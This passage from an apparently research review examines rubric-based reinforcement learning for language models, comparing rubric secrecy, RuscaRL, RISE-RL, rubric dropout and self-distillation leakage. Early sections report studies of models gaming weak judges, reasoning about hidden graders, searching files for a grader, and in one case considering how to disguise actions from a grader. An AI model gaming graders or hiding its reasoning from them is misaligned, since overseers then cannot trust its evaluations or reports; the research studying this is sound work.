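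In this example, the student policy may have learned about its rubric from its teacher as well as from rewards. The teacher had the criteria and their weights, and was told to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of its answers described their own compliance anyway, that the student picked up the habit by imitating them, and that reinforcement learning then amplified it because the judge was easy to fool. If so, the criteria leaked to the student through the teacher's answers. A similar count for a model that skipped the imitation stage would help to separate the two causes, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

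Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't solve the problem. In a second run, the teacher only had to write a complete answer using the rubric, but the student learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, the student told the reader to "Provide a quantitative example" and to discuss the effects on performance, but did neither itself. The judge gave the answer 30 out of 30. By step 896, regrading reduced the average score in this run from 0.677 to 0.362.

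### Guessing what the grader wants

The policy described so far learns from rewards and need not represent the grader. A more capable model may reason about the grader explicitly. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI describes this behaviour in its o3 model and later ones. Metagaming means reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the scenario the model has been given. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code is metagaming, even if no such tests exist.

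OpenAI examined checkpoints from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It used alignment tests from its work with Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Over this stretch, the share of responses in which o3 remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on tests of engineering ability. In some scenarios, the model began to search its files for a grader.

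Metagaming rose even where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives seem to matter more. In one test, a high score on a set of questions would supposedly block the model's release, and o3 reasoned more and more about the evaluation as training went on. This reasoning didn't increase when a low score would block the release instead.

Later alignment training had mixed effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of responses. In a test that invited the model to falsify a log, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model in the log test had stopped reasoning about oversight or had stopped writing that reasoning down.

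Anthropic's work suggests that the second possibility is realistic. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic's report on the model's testing, describes what the company calls unverbalized grader awareness. In a small number of training episodes, the model reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work but didn't mention this in its written reasoning. In one case, it considered how to disguise some of its actions from the grader. A similar analysis of behavioural tests found that the model suspected it was being tested, without saying so, in about 29% of transcripts, though a model can suspect a test without knowing anything about the marking scheme.

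Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no evasion of oversight. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the completions checked involved an attempt to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to use a service without permission. Such attempts were about as rare with Claude Mythos 5. These results are reassuring about the models' conduct, but they don't measure how often either model thinks about a grader during training.

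All of this evidence about rubrics is indirect, because OpenAI's study did not test rubric-based training. The rate of successful reward hacking in o3's training environments also remained very low. Misaligned actions became more common in some of the alignment tests and stayed at a similarly high rate in others, so metagaming had no simple relationship with behaviour. In some of these tests, o3 worked out that it was being tested but guessed wrong about which behaviour the test would reward. Whether thinking about a grader leads a model to exploit it is a separate question, and experiments that give models beliefs about their grader address it more directly.

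Metagaming weakens the argument for secrecy in one respect, because that argument depends on the assumption that a policy without the rubric will aim at general quality. A model that reasons "the scoring probably checks for certain keywords" is aiming at a rubric it has guessed, and if it has seen enough rubrics, the guess may be fairly good.

### Better judging and changing criteria

Researchers who hold this view focus on the reward, and the obvious first step is to use a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, a stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality, rated without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. It also costs more, because the judge grades every response at every step.

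Better instructions may be a simpler way to get some of the same benefit. When Wang and colleagues regraded responses using the same model with a stricter prompt, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.422. Checking the model's quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. They applied the strict prompt to finished responses, though, so it isn't clear whether a policy trained against it would find another way to earn undeserved credit.

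Yang and colleagues keep the cheap judge, but their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a new random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. Every response in a group is scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it would not affect the fever rubric, which has only three.

On average, dropout leaves the direction of training unchanged, but it adds noise, especially to responses whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one response beats its group by 5 points because of one criterion with weight 5, while another has the same lead from five criteria with weight 1 each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, the average lead is 2.5 points for both, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first response and about 1.1 for the second. Yang and colleagues' intuition is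 that a trick aimed at one criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than broad improvement does, though they don't claim to have established this mechanism.

They trained three Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and scored them on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table compares the best score from any point in ordinary training with the average scores from late in training (steps 400 to 600).

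| Model and subject | Best, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout improved the late scores in almost every case, but it only slowed the decline. The 8B model's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In every case, stopping ordinary training at its best checkpoint would have given a better score than continuing with dropout. A developer needs some way other than the training reward to recognise that checkpoint, so the self-internalization gap and dropout might work well together.

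Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which limits dropout's effect. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping groups of similar criteria together, which further raised the scores given by the stronger judge in both subjects and at all three model sizes. Dropping too much is harmful, however. At a 60% dropout rate, the 8B model's medical score was half a point lower than with ordinary training.

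### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum. Evan Chen made a similar objection to olympiad marking schemes, where contestants could collect points for fragments of a solution without solving the problem. In a medical rubric, a reminder to drink fluids may earn as many points as correctly deciding whether the patient needs an emergency room. The reminder is far easier to learn, so the policy learns it first and adds many others like it.

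A test on answers the model gave before training supports this account. Adding the name of a relevant item, with no analysis of it, raised the ordinary reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five dimensions that correspond to stages of a clinical protocol. A response gets a dimension's weight only if it meets all of that dimension's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the fever rubric, the warning signs (weight 3) and the rule about young babies (weight 2) could form one dimension, and rest and fluids (weight 5) the other. A response that covers everything except the rule about young babies gets 0.8 under the weighted sum and 0.5 under the grouped version.

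To measure the effect, the study scored Qwen3-4B on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The coverage score uses detailed criteria for each prompt, like those used in training. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria, agreed on by physicians, to judge whether the response gets the important decision right for the user.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
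| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with responses 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the policy trained with the weighted sum replied with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria. One of them requires that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text. The ProRubric policy met both criteria in 5,300 characters.

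The results support the diagnosis better than they support ProRubric as the remedy. Changing only how the criteria combine recovered part of the loss, and shortening the responses alone did almost nothing. But in medicine, asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, and it needed no groups or failure clauses. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness and the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2. All of these medical policies remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses reached 66.3, well above the untrained model, although at the larger model size it lowered performance on science questions by 12 points.

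The study also included RuscaRL, which shows part of the rubric to the policy early in training and then withdraws it. The RuscaRL policy's appropriateness fell as far as that of the policy that never saw a rubric. In this comparison at least, the choice of reward had a much larger effect than whether the policy briefly saw part of the rubric or never saw any of it.

### Whether imperfect secrecy still helps

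Defenders of secrecy can accept most of this evidence and still prefer to hide the rubric. Rewards reveal the criteria, but they may do so slowly, whereas a policy with the rubric in its prompt could write to every criterion from the first step. The panel gave Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model 0.25 on medical prompts without the rubric and 0.75 with it. After hundreds of training steps with the weak judge, the best score without the rubric was 0.38, about a quarter of the way from 0.25 to 0.75. In science, training closed about a sixth of the corresponding gap.

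Hiding the criteria helps when they are specific, because a policy is unlikely to discover from a few scores that one of them requires the term "chelate ring". It offers much less protection against general habits, such as writing longer answers or adding disclaimers, because these earn reward on nearly every prompt. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps of training, with the rubric hidden throughout.

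The policy that Zhou and colleagues trained with an always-visible rubric scored low on HealthBench. This also favours some secrecy, but the policy may have come to depend on the rubric rather than learned to exploit the judge. Measuring the exploitation rate in two otherwise identical runs, one with the rubric visible and one with it hidden, would show how long hiding it delays exploitation.

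## Whether the gains last once the rubric is removed

A policy trained with the rubric in its prompt may learn what a good answer about a child's fever contains, including the rule about young babies, or it may learn only to turn a list of criteria into an answer. The second skill doesn't help a parent who supplies no list. Either way, the policy earns the same reward while the rubric is in the prompt, so the difference appears only when it has to answer from the user's prompt alone.

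The fair comparison for a policy that saw the rubric during training is with one trained on the same prompts with the rubric hidden. Beating the untrained model isn't enough, because ordinary rubric training does that without disclosing the rubric. RuscaRL beat the hidden-rubric policy in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but not in a rerun published in August 2026.

### A rerun with the opposite result

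*RISE-RL* presents a competing method of the same name and uses RuscaRL as a baseline. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, trained on 86,355 RubricHub prompts in separate runs for writing, chat, health and science. The judge was gpt-oss-120b. No model had the rubric during testing. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

| Training | 4B model | 14B model |
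|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 57.1 |
| Rubric hidden | 56.2 | 67.2 |
| RuscaRL | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| RISE-RL | 57.5 | 70.5 |

RuscaRL improved the larger model by 1.8 points, while training with the rubric hidden improved it by 10.1. The reported standard deviations come from testing one checkpoint three times, so they don't rule out an unlucky training run. But bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because RuscaRL scored below hidden-rubric training in all 16 comparisons, which came from eight separate runs.

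How well the gains lasted varied widely by benchmark, which the averages don't show. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, RuscaRL raised the 14B model's score from 21.1 to 46.0, not far below the 49.9 from hidden-rubric training. On HealthBench, RuscaRL raised the score by 7.1 points, about half the gain from hidden-rubric training. On a creative writing test, the model's score fell from 64.9 to 42.8 with RuscaRL, while hidden-rubric training left the score unchanged.

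### The fall in reward

The RuscaRL runs lasted 500 steps and removed nearly all the criteria from the prompts between about steps 90 and 110. *RISE-RL* plots the training reward for two of these runs, the 4B model on writing and the 14B model on chat. In both, the reward was high while the criteria were in the prompts and collapsed when they were removed. It then recovered slowly but ended below its earlier level.

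This drop in reward looks worse than it is, because some of it was inevitable. Before step 100, the policy saw about half the criteria, on average, when it wrote the responses that the judge scored. Afterwards, it saw only the user's prompt. The conditioning gap would have lowered the scores even if the training had done no harm. It is also unsurprising that the reward stayed below its assisted level, since hidden-rubric training in Rezaei and colleagues' experiments recovered less than a fifth of the gap.

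Of the two plotted runs, the 14B chat model more than doubled its Arena-Hard score, while the 4B writing model gained 0.6 points on one writing test and lost 1.6 on the other. So the collapse shows that the policy had been using the rubric, but it is weak evidence of how much the policy had learned.

### Guided and unguided responses in one group

*RISE-RL* suggests that the lasting damage comes from the way GRPO compares responses. RuscaRL puts responses that had a lot of help in the same group as responses that had none. Suppose a group has two guided responses, which the policy wrote with criteria in view, and two unguided ones:

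| Response | Reward | Advantage in the mixed group | Advantage among unguided responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 0.9 | +1.21 | |
| Guided | 0.8 | +0.73 | |
| Unguided | 0.5 | −0.73 | +1 |
| Unguided | 0.4 | −1.21 | −1 |

The response that scored 0.5 is the better of the policy's two unaided attempts. When it is compared only with the other unaided attempt, its advantage is +1, so GRPO makes it more likely. In the mixed group, its advantage is −0.73, so GRPO makes it less likely.

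This could matter because the policy may not switch to writing the guided responses. RuscaRL reinforces them on the plain prompt, but they may be very improbable without the criteria, so the policy could lose its own reasonable habits before it acquires better ones. In the 4B writing run, the policy's choice of words became much less predictable during the guided phase, which fits this account. In the 14B chat run, predictability stayed near its starting level, so the evidence from the training curves is mixed.

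Another test kept RISE-RL's criteria and guided responses but put those responses in the same group as the unguided ones. The 4B model then scored lower on all four writing and health benchmarks tested. This test isolates the effect of mixing guided and unguided responses much better than the comparison with RuscaRL, which differs from RISE-RL in several other ways.

Mixing guided and unguided responses may be tolerable if few are guided. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, put one guided response in a group with seven unguided ones, and only when none of the seven met every criterion. If the guided response scores 0.9, four unguided ones score 0.5 and three score 0.4, the mean is 0.51, so the better unguided responses are just below the mean. The policy also writes the guided response by revising its own best attempt, which probably keeps it closer to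 what the policy would write unaided.

Bi and colleagues trained a 7B model this way, and it beat one trained only on final-answer correctness by 5.4 to 8.4 points, depending on the subject. Some of that gain comes from the rubric reward rather than the guidance. Two other methods that mix in outside material, one a stronger model's answers and the other critiques, became unstable in the same experiments.

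*ADHint* (2025) describes a similar problem with hints in reasoning tasks. Under an earlier method, heavy hinting inflated the training reward without improving benchmark scores. To address this, *ADHint* factors in how hard a problem is with and without the hint when calculating advantages.

### How RISE-RL uses the rubric

RISE-RL keeps the guided responses out of GRPO altogether. For each prompt in the early part of training, it follows these steps:

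1. The policy writes eight responses from the user's prompt, and GRPO compares them only with one another.
2. The program multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of responses that missed it, then selects up to five criteria with the highest totals.
3. The policy writes eight more responses with those criteria added to the prompt.
4. The judge scores the new responses against the full rubric, and the program keeps those that beat the unguided average.
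5. A separate loss makes the kept responses more likely from the user's prompt alone.

Suppose all eight unguided responses to the fever question recommend rest and fluids, six omit the warning signs and all eight omit the rule about young babies. The totals are 0 for rest and fluids, 3 × 6 = 18 for the warning signs and 2 × 8 = 16 for the rule about babies. The guided prompt includes the last two criteria but not rest and fluids, which the policy already covers.

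Within the separate loss, each token's update has a weight of

γ / (p + γ)

where p is the token's current probability from the user's prompt alone and γ is 0.1. If "If", the start of the warning about young babies, has a probability of 0.01, its weight is 0.91. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.10. Training therefore concentrates on words that the policy would rarely have written unaided. The theoretically correct ratio that Zhou and colleagues tried and rejected does the reverse, since it almost cancels the update for such words.

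Guided responses' lead over unguided ones shrinks during training. RISE-RL stops the guidance around when this lead levels off, which was step 60 for the 14B model in the health domain. The table shows what happened when guidance stopped at other times.

| Guidance stopped at step | HealthBench | Average of three health tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rubric always hidden) | 57.9 | 70.9 |
| 20 | 58.5 | 72.0 |
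| 40 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| 60 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 59.2 | 72.0 |
| Never | 56.0 | 71.1 |

Stopping guidance early beat hidden-rubric training at every stopping point tested, so the timing didn't have to be exact. An automatic rule, which stopped guidance once the training reward had risen by 0.1, did about as well as hand-picked timing in writing and better in science. Permanent guidance lowered the HealthBench score by 2 points, much less than the 15-point drop Zhou and colleagues found when they always showed the rubric. The drop may be smaller because RISE-RL keeps training the policy on plain prompts throughout.

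Changing other parts of the method hurt more. With the 4B model, the full version averaged 63.1 on the two science tests. The average fell to 60.4 without the filter in step 4, to 59.5 with five criteria chosen at random, and to 60.5 with the five most heavily weighted. Hidden-rubric training averaged 61.1, so badly chosen or unfiltered guidance was slightly worse than none. All of that deficit came from GPQA-Diamond, which had the noisiest scores of the eight benchmarks. On ResearchQA, every guided version beat hidden-rubric training by at least 1.4 points. On writing tasks, showing five missed criteria worked better than showing one, ten or all of them.

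Guidance has a modest overall advantage over hidden-rubric training, at 1.3 points for the 4B model and 3.3 for the 14B model. The 4B model gained less than half a point on three of the eight benchmarks. Guidance nearly doubles the time per step while it is in use, but on writing tasks, hidden-rubric training still scored lower when given the same total time (58.2 against 59.4).

A single, selected example shows the improvement that disclosure is supposed to produce. A health question about travel during pregnancy had a criterion requiring a disclaimer and advice to consult an obstetrician before the trip. The starting model missed this criterion in all eight responses. By step 300, the hidden-rubric policy still missed it in five of eight, while the RISE-RL policy met it in all eight without seeing it.

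### Why the two papers disagree

Both papers report training a 4B Qwen3 model on medical prompts, and the two models' starting scores on their HealthBench tests were within three points of each other. RuscaRL gained 16.3 points in Zhou and colleagues' experiment and 6.1 in the rerun. Hidden-rubric training, the ordinary method, gained 9.4 points in the original and 14.6 in the rerun. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well hidden-rubric training works.

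The rerun used more than six times as many medical prompts and a different judge, gpt-oss-120b instead of Qwen3-32B. A better judge and more data could strengthen hidden-rubric training and leave less to gain from disclosing the rubric. But they do not explain why RuscaRL gained so little with the same data and judge.

The number of passes through the data may matter more. Zhou and colleagues withdrew the rubric after about the first of five passes, so their policy trained on each prompt about once with the rubric and about four more times without it. In the rerun, 500 steps covered the health and science prompts little more than once, so the policy almost never returned without the rubric to a prompt it had answered with it. Neither paper tests this hypothesis, and RuscaRL also did badly in the rerun's 4B chat run, even though that run made about three passes.

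RubricHub's long rubrics are another possible cause. *RISE-RL* suggests that too many criteria in the prompt distract the policy from the user's request, which would fit the result that including five criteria worked better than including all of them.

Tuning probably favoured RISE-RL. The rerun used one withdrawal schedule for RuscaRL throughout, while RISE-RL's stopping point was set separately for each model and subject using preliminary runs. RuscaRL was also the only one of the three methods with a penalty for drifting from the original model. But Zhou and colleagues used the same penalty, and the same schedule for their own 4B Qwen3 model, so neither choice can be the whole explanation.

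Researchers who propose a method also have little reason to spend weeks improving competing methods. This applies to Zhou and colleagues too, who ran hidden-rubric training as a baseline. Both teams include researchers from the carmaker Li Auto, so commercial rivalry is not an obvious factor.

A university group has since run RuscaRL too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B on 2,460 science questions from RubricHub and tested it without the rubric:

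| Training | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | GPQA-Diamond | RubricHub science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 81.4 | 42.8 | 50.8 |
| Rubric hidden | 69.4 | 84.0 | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| RuscaRL | 69.3 | 81.2 | 41.9 | 53.1 |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 71.9 | 85.8 | 47.6 | 55.0 |

RuscaRL kept clear gains on two tests and none on the other two. Its average was 2 points below hidden-rubric training, a much smaller gap than in *RISE-RL*. This comparison is also confounded, because the hidden-rubric version standardised each criterion's score separately while RuscaRL standardised only the total. Huang and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they trained for only 1.3 passes through the questions.

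Their progress measurements suggest that RuscaRL kept its early gains after the rubric was removed but then stalled. They tracked six scientific skills and reported the score on the weakest one. In an exploratory comparison at update 50, about 30 updates after the rubric was removed, RuscaRL scored 44.9 and their own method 42.3. At update 100 of the main comparison, RuscaRL scored 45.2 and their method 49.4.

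On current evidence, briefly showing the model the rubric can produce lasting gains, but RuscaRL's way of doing this is unreliable outside the original experiments. RISE-RL looks better, but its results still need independent replication.

### Hints and partial solutions

Researchers have studied the same question with hints, in tasks that have more objective tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found lasting gains with AutoScaffold, their system of temporary advice. It never mixes guided and unguided responses in one group. With the advice removed, accuracy in answering questions with a search engine was 4.0 points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the gain was just as large on five question sets outside the training data. In mathematics the gain was 1.4 to 2.0 points.

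They also trained a model to write programs for graphics chips, using a rubric-based reward. The share of correct programs rose from 59% to 63% on the easiest level, from 50% to 54% on the next, and by only one point on the hardest. The advice in these experiments was not the rubric itself.

Poor advice during training can make a model perform worse even after the advice is removed. AutoScaffold normally tests each new strategy on held-out tasks before using it in training. Without this check, success on household tasks fell to 79.8%, about 7 percentage points below ordinary reinforcement learning.

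*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gave models parts of worked solutions as hints during training. On tests without hints, the models averaged 62.6 if the hints had been withdrawn gradually and 60.8 if they had stayed fixed. The paper takes this as evidence that the models did not become dependent on hints. That may be true of the models whose hints were withdrawn, but the lower score with fixed hints is what we would expect if those models had become dependent.

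Xia and colleagues build the concern about removal into the choice of hint. Their measure of reliance, which compares a correct solution's probability with and without the hint, has two parts:

reliance = log(success rate with the hint / success rate without it) + change in the kind of correct solution

The last term is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so if a hint doubles the success rate, reliance is at least log 2, or 0.69. Reliance is higher if the hint also leads the model to solutions that it would rarely find alone. The system trains a second model to write hints, and rewards it for hints that have low reliance and produce a mix of successes and failures.

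Xia and colleagues favor hints that the solution relies on little, which is nearly the opposite of RISE-RL's preference for words that the policy would hardly ever write unaided. The difference makes sense because the two methods train on different prompts. Xia and colleagues update the policy with the hint still in the prompt, so the lesson carries over only if the solution is already plausible without the hint. RISE-RL updates the policy on the user's prompt alone, so it can try to teach something less familiar. A policy may never mention a criterion such as the rule about young babies unprompted, and a preference for low reliance would tend to exclude the hint that supplies it.

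## Whether a teacher's hidden information passes into the student

In self-distillation, the student's prompt never contains the rubric, so the rubric never has to be removed. But the student imitates a teacher that has the rubric or, in mathematics, a worked solution, and it may learn to act as if it had that text too. Most of the evidence on this kind of leakage comes from mathematics.

### A student that cites a solution it never saw

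Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, trained a model with OPSD, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with a worked solution in its context. They gave the trained model a problem about whether the average of a sample of prices was within $1 of the population average. The prompt contained no solution, but the model wrote that "the reference solution uses 9 values" and so assumed that the sample had nine prices. Later it wrote that the reference solution gave the answer "No", which contradicted its own calculation, and it rechecked its work.

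This problem affects the model's reasoning as well as its wording. The model had no solution to consult, so it guessed what one might contain and then doubted its own arithmetic because of that guess.

Over 100 training steps, such references became steadily more common. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The divergence between student and teacher, which training tries to reduce, dropped for a few steps and then levelled off near its starting value. When the teacher was a separate model that saw only the question, the divergence fell steadily.

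### The loss that no student can remove

Yang, Qin and colleagues explain the flat divergence with a short theorem. At a given position in the student's response, the teacher gives token v probability P_T(v, r) when its hidden text is r, and the student gives it probability P_S(v), which cannot depend on r. The distillation loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions, averaged over the hidden texts that could accompany the question.

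Now let P_avg(v) be the teacher's probability averaged over those hidden texts. The logarithm inside the KL divergence splits into two parts:

log(P_T / P_S) = log(P_T / P_avg) + log(P_avg / P_S)

Averaging each part over the tokens and the hidden texts gives

distillation loss = KL(P_avg, P_S) + I(next token; hidden text)

Training can reduce the KL term, which reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the average teacher's. The other term is the mutual information, which measures how much the hidden text helps predict the teacher's next token when the question and the response so far are already known. This term doesn't contain P_S, so no change to the student can reduce it.

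Suppose a problem has two equally likely reference solutions, one using algebra and the other using a diagram. The teacher gives the token "Let" a probability of 0.9 if it has the algebraic solution and 0.1 if it has the diagram solution. The table groups all other tokens into a single alternative and gives the loss in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

| Student's probability for "Let" | Loss with algebra | Loss with diagram | Average loss | Achievable part |
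|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.226 | 0.551 | 0.388 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.758 | 0.879 | 0.511 |

The best student gives "Let" a probability of 0.5, which leaves a loss of about 0.37 nats. A student that commits to algebra exactly matches the teacher half the time but has a much higher average loss.

The exact formula applies to this form of the KL divergence. RGSD instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose minimum is similar but doesn't have this simple expression.

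### Does the theorem explain the leakage?

Adding a constant to a loss does not change its gradient, so on average OPSD pushes the student in the same direction as a harmless method that trains the student to match the average teacher. Yang, Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and look for the harm in individual training samples.

In the example, a student at 0.5 gets a push of +0.4 towards "Let" when the sample comes with the algebraic solution and −0.4 when it comes with the diagram. The pushes cancel on average, but each one moves the student according to a text it can't see. Early in training, the common pull towards the average teacher is much stronger than these pushes. Once the student is close to the average teacher, only the pushes are left. Yang, Qin and colleagues argue that they accumulate, and that the student gradually learns spurious associations between questions and hidden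 solutions.

This last step is plausible but unproven. Most training has some noise that persists near the optimum, and it often does little harm. Random updates could make the student drift without teaching it anything about reference solutions. The learning rate may also have mattered. OPSD's was ten times GRPO's, following OPSD's original implementation, and a higher rate makes every noisy update larger.

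The formula also suggests a simpler explanation for the citations. Suppose the teacher writes "the reference solution" with probability 0.2 whichever solution it has, because it has one, and the student starts at 0.001. The average teacher's probability is also 0.2, so the mutual information for this phrase is zero and the whole difference belongs to the achievable part of the loss. A perfect student, trained without noise, would learn to cite a reference solution as often as its teacher does, and would have to invent the contents. Yang, Qin and colleagues mention that students may copy phrases such as "according to the hint", but they attribute leakage mainly to the mutual information.

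One of their experiments fits both accounts. They trained one student only towards the teacher's most likely token at each position, and restricted another to adjusting the probability of its own most likely token. Leakage rose for both students and under ordinary OPSD, most for the student trained on the teacher's top choice and least for the one restricted to its own. They attribute this to the teacher's top choice concentrating the hidden information in a single token. But a student that copies the teacher's most likely tokens would also pick up its phrases fastest.

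If the main problem is a habit of speech, developers can remove the offending text from training, much as RGSD leaves out the reasoning, where its teacher tends to mention the criteria. If the problem is accumulated noise, cleaning up the wording will hide it without fixing it.

### When the hidden text is a rubric

Yang, Qin and colleagues did not test rubrics, so applying their theorem to rubrics is an inference. If the student could work out the entire rubric from the prompt, each prompt would have only one possible rubric. The average teacher would then be the same as the actual teacher, and the mutual information would be zero.

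Real rubrics are somewhere in between. Almost any rubric for the fever question would include the warning signs, so the teacher would raise the probability of mentioning them whoever wrote the rubric. Rubric writers might disagree about whether to include the cost of treatment. Suppose half the rubrics include it, and the teacher begins a sentence about cost with probability 0.6 if the rubric includes it and 0.4 otherwise. The remaining loss is 0.02 nats, about an eighteenth of the amount in the algebra example. But a criterion that requires the exact term "chelate ring" could change the teacher's probability for that term a lot, and the student would have little chance of predicting the change.

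Earlier results are consistent with this. Mismatched rubrics worked in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, which suggests that much of what a student learns is common to many rubrics. Zheng and colleagues' student also got much closer to its rubric teacher before levelling off than the OPSD student got to its own teacher, although the experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

What the student "could infer" also depends on the student. The final answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so it gives a perfect mathematician no extra information. Yang, Qin and colleagues instead treat the solution as uncertain from the student's point of view. This is reasonable for their models, especially since their training set kept only problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed on all four attempts. The same hidden text can therefore be risky for a weak student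 but nearly harmless for a strong one. Leakage may also look worse in experiments that select very hard problems.

### Letting the reward set the direction

Yang, Qin and colleagues propose a method called RLSD, in which the student no longer imitates the teacher. It works as follows:

1. The student writes eight responses to a question, and an automatic check marks each one right or wrong.
2. GRPO turns the marks into an advantage A for each response, as usual.
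3. The teacher, which has the correct final answer, computes the probability of every token that the student wrote.
4. The program gives more of the credit or blame to some tokens than to others, according to the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

For a response with a positive advantage, a token's weight is

w = (teacher's probability) / (student's probability)

For a response with a negative advantage, the program turns the ratio upside down, so that tokens the teacher finds unlikely get more of the blame. It then limits w to between 0.8 and 1.2 and calculates

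token's advantage = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × w]

Suppose A is +1 and λ is 0.5. If the teacher assigns a decisive step a probability of 0.6 and the student assigns it 0.5, the step has a weight of 1.2 and an advantage of 1.1. A filler word to which both assign the same probability has an advantage of 1. The teacher can't make a positive advantage negative, because w is always positive. It also can't introduce a phrase such as "the reference solution", because the student trains only on words it generated itself.

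The hidden answer can influence what the student learns, but only within narrow limits. Yang, Qin and colleagues conclude that it affects only the size of each update and never its direction, which is true only of individual tokens. The update for a whole response adds up the contributions of many tokens, so giving some of them more weight changes the direction of the total. With these settings, the hidden answer changes no token's advantage by more than 10%, and λ falls to zero over the first 50 steps, which makes RLSD ordinary GRPO for the remaining 150.

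They tested the method on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that can read images, with five sets of reasoning problems:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
| OPSD | 52.5 |
| SDPO | 52.7 |
| GRPO and OPSD together | 52.9 |
| GRPO | 53.9 |
| RLSD | 56.2 |

A gain of 2.3 points over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment. The comparison with OPSD is uneven, because OPSD's teacher had full reasoning traces from a much larger model, while RLSD's teacher had only the final answer. RLSD may have leaked less partly because its teacher had less hidden information. The published leakage counts cover OPSD and its two variants but not RLSD, so the claim that RLSD prevents leakage depends on the mathematical argument.

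### A partial replication

In *CEPO*, Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026) reran these methods while developing their own. They trained two smaller Qwen3-VL models for 50 steps on 3,000 geometry problems and tested them on five sets of visual reasoning problems. Every teacher had the correct final answer but no worked solution.

The CEPO method changes the ratio that RLSD uses by dividing the teacher's probability by that of a second teacher, which is given a wrong answer from one of the student's failed attempts. A filler word is about equally likely under both answers, so its weight stays near 1. A step that makes sense only given the right answer gets more credit.

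| Training | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 57.4 |
| OPSD | 35.0 | 56.2 |
| SDPO | 35.7 | 55.8 |
| RLSD | 41.0 | 58.5 |
| CEPO | 43.4 | 60.6 |

(The paper prints RLSD's average for the 2B model as 40.05, but the five scores behind it average 40.97.)

OPSD and SDPO made both models worse, which supports Yang, Qin and colleagues' finding that imitating an informed teacher can do damage. Heakl and colleagues describe these results as confirmation of leakage, but they infer it from accuracy without counting any leaks. GRPO, which has no teacher, also made the 4B model slightly worse, so lower accuracy alone can't identify leakage. Still, a drop of nearly five points in the 2B model suggests that something other than ordinary training noise went wrong.

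RLSD's advantage over GRPO was less impressive this time. It scored about the same as GRPO with the 2B model and 1.1 points higher with the 4B model, where it barely beat the untrained model. CEPO scored highest, but its learning rate was five times that of the other methods, so the second teacher may not account for all of its lead.

### Taking the hidden information away

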